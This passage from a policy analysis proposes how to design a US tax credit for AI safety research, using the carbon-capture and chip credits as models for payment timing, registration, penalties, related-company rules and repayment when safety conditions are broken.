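The US tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide shows two ways a credit can go wrong after Congress passes it. Companies claimed about $894 million before regulators had approved their monitoring plans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Five Fast Facts about Oversight of the 45Q Tax Credit* (2024). Other companies have done the work but face long delays in approval, which they need before they can claim the credit.

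A safety credit has to avoid both problems. The chip credit is a model for most of the clauses, including one that makes companies repay the credit if they break its conditions.

### When the developer gets the money

A company that takes the chip credit in cash gets one payment a year. The law treats the payment as made when the tax return is due or when the company files it, whichever is later. On that schedule, a developer would wait more than 15 months for the credit on research it did in January.

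Companies asked for quarterly payments and a 45-day limit on processing claims, but the IRS refused both. Federal law typically requires the IRS to pay interest on refunds it issues more than 45 days after the filing deadline, according to Money. This interest compensates a large developer for the delay but doesn't help a start-up that has run out of cash.

A $25 million refund could also face an extra review, because the IRS generally has to report corporate refunds of more than $5 million to the Joint Committee on Taxation before paying them. During the consultation on the chip rules, someone asked whether this requirement applied to cash payments of the credit, and the IRS declined to answer. A safety bill should specify whether it applies.

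The IRS also has fewer people to process claims. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reports that the IRS workforce fell by 25%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of severe risks to the IRS's future operations, though it found that the agency processed returns about as well in the 2025 filing season as in earlier years. Most of that season came before the cuts, and a claim for safety research takes more judgement than an ordinary return.

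Automatic federal budget cuts can also reduce cash payments. When Congress created the cash option for energy credits, it increased the payments by 6.0445%, which exactly offsets a 5.7% cut. Without a similar clause, such a cut would take about $1.4 million from the example credit.

Congress could pay developers in advance, for example by sending 80% of the expected credit in quarterly instalments. At a 4.2% interest rate, receiving the full $25 million one year earlier would be worth only about $1 million to a large developer. If the developer then spent $60 million on safety instead of the expected $100 million, it would have received $20 million for a $15 million credit, and the IRS would have to recover $5 million. Advance payments make more sense for small safety companies, with a low cap to limit losses if the companies fail.

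### Registration without a bottleneck

Registration is meant to stop false and duplicate claims before any money goes out. After registering for the chip credit, a company must update its details if the plant changes hands. It also declares on its tax return, under penalty of perjury, that it hasn't made a prohibited expansion abroad. An AI developer could similarly declare that it had published its findings and kept its safety policy in force.

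The registration system has to exist before companies need it. Congress created the chip credit in August 2022, but the online portal didn't open until December 22, 2023. Companies that spent money in 2022 couldn't register in time, and the IRS warned them to expect closer scrutiny of their returns. A safety credit could avoid this problem by starting only after its registration portal opens.

Companies made the $894 million of carbon claims without the required Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approval of their plans for monitoring carbon stored underground. Taxpayers for Common Sense calls the claims fraud, although a missing approval doesn't prove that a company stored no carbon. An automatic check for an approved plan would have stopped the claims.

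Companies that turn captured carbon into products have the opposite problem. The Department of Energy reviews their emissions calculations, and the IRS then decides whether to approve them. GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026) found that these companies face delays and uncertainty. It recommended that the agencies decide how many months of data a company needs before it can start claiming the credit. The IRS and the Department of Energy rejected five of the report's six recommendations.

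Relying on another agency is also risky because its programmes can end. In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending the reporting programme through which companies submit their monitoring plans. If a safety credit required approval from an AI agency that later closed, no developer could claim it.

A better rule would limit registration to facts the IRS can check quickly, such as who owns the developer and whether its safety policy is public. The IRS could judge the research itself in an audit, or beforehand if the developer asked. Congress should also set a deadline, after which the claim goes ahead subject to audit. One respondent to the chip consultation suggested 90 days for the IRS to review a registration, 14 days for the company to correct it and 45 days for a second review, but the IRS would not commit to any timetable.

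### Penalties for claiming too much

The 20% penalty for excessive payments of the chip and energy credits is too low to deter deliberate false claims on its own. A developer that claims an extra $6.25 million keeps it if nobody notices, and repays it with a $1.25 million penalty if the IRS catches the claim. False claims are therefore profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 83%. A 100% penalty would lower that threshold to 50%. Congress could reserve the higher rate for deliberate false claims and keep 20% for careless ones.

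If nonprofits can claim the credit, the penalty has to apply to them too. The Internal Revenue Code does this for energy credits by charging any excess payment and the penalty as a tax, even on an organisation that normally owes none.

Companies need a way to correct honest mistakes. The IRS lets a company fix a numerical error in its chip claim on an amended return. But, as with the payroll-tax offset, a company that misses the deadline for choosing cash can't choose it later.

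### Treating related companies as one

Suppose Congress caps refunds at $5 million per company. A group that spends $100 million on safety could divide the work among five subsidiaries, each of which spends $20 million and claims $5 million. The group would collect the full $25 million despite the cap.

A group could also get around a rule that limited refunds to loss-making companies by putting its safety team in a separate company. If it owned 79% of that company, just below the level at which the two could file a joint tax return, the company would report its own loss however profitable its parent was.

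The research credit prevents this by treating companies under more than 50% common ownership as one and ignoring payments between them. A safety credit could copy both rules. Otherwise, xAI could increase its claim by paying another part of SpaceX an inflated price for computing. Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI are below 50%, so those developers would still claim separately.

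The same rule matters for a credit that rewards only increases in spending. Without it, a group could move its safety team to a new subsidiary every year and report all the team's costs as an increase.

### Overlap with the research credit and the deduction

Most technical safety work probably qualifies for the research credit already. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the safety credit to "complement" existing incentives, but its plan doesn't say whether a developer could claim both credits for the same spending.

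The table shows how much a taxpaying developer would earn from an extra dollar of safety research under different rules. Under the most popular version of the research credit, that dollar earns 14 cents now but raises the developer's baseline for the next three years, which reduces its credits in those years by about 6.5 cents in present value.

| Rule | Credit now (cents) | Later research credits lost (cents) | Net (cents) |
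|---|---|---|---|
| Research credit only, as today | 14 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Both credits | 39 | 6.5 | 32.5 |
| Safety credit only, but spending still raises the research baseline | 25 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Safety credit only, with no effect on the research baseline | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The credit for rare-disease drugs, which Arbel takes as a model, uses the third rule. If Congress copied that rule, a 25% safety credit would add only 11 cents per dollar of safety spending to what the developer gets today. Leaving that spending out of the research baseline would raise the gain to 17.5 cents. Allowing both credits would add the full 25 cents, at a higher cost to the Treasury.

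Congress must also decide whether to copy the research credit's rule against deducting costs that the credit has already covered. The Congressional Research Service explains that this rule, in Section 280C of the tax code, lets a company keep its full deduction if it accepts a 21% smaller credit. Whichever option it chose under the rule, a taxpaying developer would keep $19.75 million of the example credit.

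A loss-making developer that gets a refund should take the full $25 million and give up the deduction. Giving it up makes the developer's tax loss $25 million smaller, but if it couldn't have used that loss for ten years, this costs only about $3.5 million in today's money. For a nonrefundable credit, Congress should add a rule that restores the deduction if the credit expires, because otherwise the developer could lose both.

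Any exemption from the base erosion and anti-abuse tax (BEAT) also has to be in the statute. Companies asked the IRS to treat cash payments of the chip credit as tax already paid when calculating BEAT, but the IRS concluded that the law didn't allow it.

### Breaking the safety conditions

A company must repay all or part of an ordinary investment credit if it sells the subsidised equipment within five years. PolicyRisk's *§50 Other Special Rules* puts the repayment at 100% of the credit in the first year, falling by 20 percentage points each year after that.

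A company must also repay the whole chip credit if it carries out a major expansion of its chip manufacturing in China or another country of concern within ten years. It can avoid repayment by abandoning the expansion within 45 days of being notified. The rule applies even if the company took the credit in cash, according to PolicyRisk's *§48D Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*.

Safety research leaves no equipment to sell, so a rule for recovering a safety credit would have to depend on the developer's behaviour. The conditions should be ones an outsider can check, such as whether the developer published its results or ran the tests it had promised before releasing a model. A general duty to be "safe" would lead to years of litigation. But if the developer writes its own safety policy, the threat of repayment gives it a reason to promise less, so Congress would need to set the least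 that the policy must contain.

If a developer received $25 million a year for ten years and then broke a condition, it would owe $250 million under the chip rule and $75 million under the five-year scale. The five-year scale seems more reasonable, since the developer did the research and the public still has the results. A 45-day grace period would suit a missed publication deadline but not the release of an untested model, which the developer can't undo.

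Repayment would be a threat even to a developer with large losses. The law adds the repayment to the company's tax bill, so past losses don't reduce it, and the company can't use other credits against it. A developer with no taxable income and $4 billion of unused research credits would still have to pay in cash.

If the developer had sold the credit, it should still be the one to repay, because the buyer has no control over its behaviour.

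### If the developer is bought or fails

The purchase of a business shouldn't by itself trigger repayment. The ordinary investment credit has exceptions for certain tax-free mergers and, under the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 50. Other special rules*, for a company that merely changes its legal form and keeps a substantial interest in the business. The second exception would suit a restructuring like OpenAI's in 2025. In either case, the new owner should take on the safety conditions along with the business.

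A rule based on ownership would not cover some deals. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company. After a deal like that, the original company might still owe the repayment but have little left to pay it with. Congress could extend the liability to any company that takes over most of a developer's staff or technology.

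A developer that fails after doing the work shouldn't have to repay anything. If a failed developer claimed too much or broke a condition, the IRS can cancel any unused credit. But if the developer has already received cash, the IRS has to claim against an insolvent company, behind lenders with security over its assets. If the IRS recovered 30 cents on the dollar, the Treasury would lose $17.5 million of a $25 million claim.

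Holding back part of the refund would reduce this risk at little cost to the developer. Suppose the IRS paid $20 million in the usual way and the other $5 million three years later. At a 4.2% interest rate, the refund's value would fall from $24.0 million to $23.4 million. The IRS could then recover an overclaim of up to a fifth of the refund without collecting any money from the developer.

### A ten-year credit with a 20-year carryforward

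A nonrefundable credit could keep costing the government money after the ten-year limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. If the credit ran from 2027 to 2036, a developer could carry the final year's credit forward until 2056.

The developer with a 15-year wait would first use its 2027 credit in 2042. If it earned $25 million of credits every year, it would have $250 million unused when the programme ended. The programme would therefore appear to have cost nothing when Congress decided whether to renew it. Shortening the carryforward to ten years would limit the later cost but would make this developer's credits worthless unless Congress paid out the unused part.

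The cash option needs to last as long as the credit. Carbon capture plants can earn their credit for 12 years, but ordinary businesses can't choose cash for tax years after 2032. A plant that opens in 2031 can therefore take cash for two years at most, and must use or sell its credits for the other ten.

The chip credit's deadline applies to the start of construction, so a company can start building in December 2026 and earn the credit years later. A research project has no clear starting point, and developers could start projects in name only just before the deadline. A safety credit's deadline should instead apply to the date of the spending. The repayment rules must continue after the deadline, or a developer could drop its safety policy the day after its last credit.

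### Figures to publish

The most recent public IRS data on how companies use the research credit are from 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. The IRS has newer data on cash payments for energy credits, but they became public only in October 2026, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Report Shows Success of IRA's Direct Pay Program* (2026). The data show that schools, local governments and other tax-exempt bodies made more than 2,600 filings and received over $2.5 billion in two years.

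GAO found that no agency is responsible for evaluating the carbon credit. A safety bill should name an agency to do this and require it to publish annual figures separately for taxpaying groups, independent labs, start-ups and nonprofits.

| Figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Credits earned | Independent labs do safety work but stop claiming |
| Credits used against tax | Taxpaying groups use nearly all of theirs within five years, and independent labs use less than 10% |
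| Refunds, and the time taken to pay them | Small companies register but wait more than a year after filing |
| Credits sold, and the price | Sellers get less than 80 cents on the dollar, or find no buyer |
| Credits expired | Most belong to the companies that Congress wanted to encourage |
| Repayments demanded and collected | The IRS demands large amounts but collects little |
| Safety staff and computing used | Claimed spending rises much faster than either |

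Pecoraro and colleagues found the 10% in the table for mostly loss-making companies. If independent labs did no better, a nonrefundable credit would not be working for them.

Tax confidentiality could prevent publication, because figures for a category with only two or three developers would reveal what each one claimed. Congress could solve this by requiring developers to agree to publication when they claim the credit. Politicians are already interested in such figures. The same month, seven senators questioned Meta's use of billions of dollars of research credits while it was building AI data centres, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

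An evaluator also needs to know what developers spent on safety before the credit began. Congress could require each developer to report its safety staff and computing for the previous two years when it first registers, using the same definitions as the credit. If the credit rewarded only increases, a developer would have a reason to understate those figures, so the IRS should check them against payroll records and computing bills from those years.
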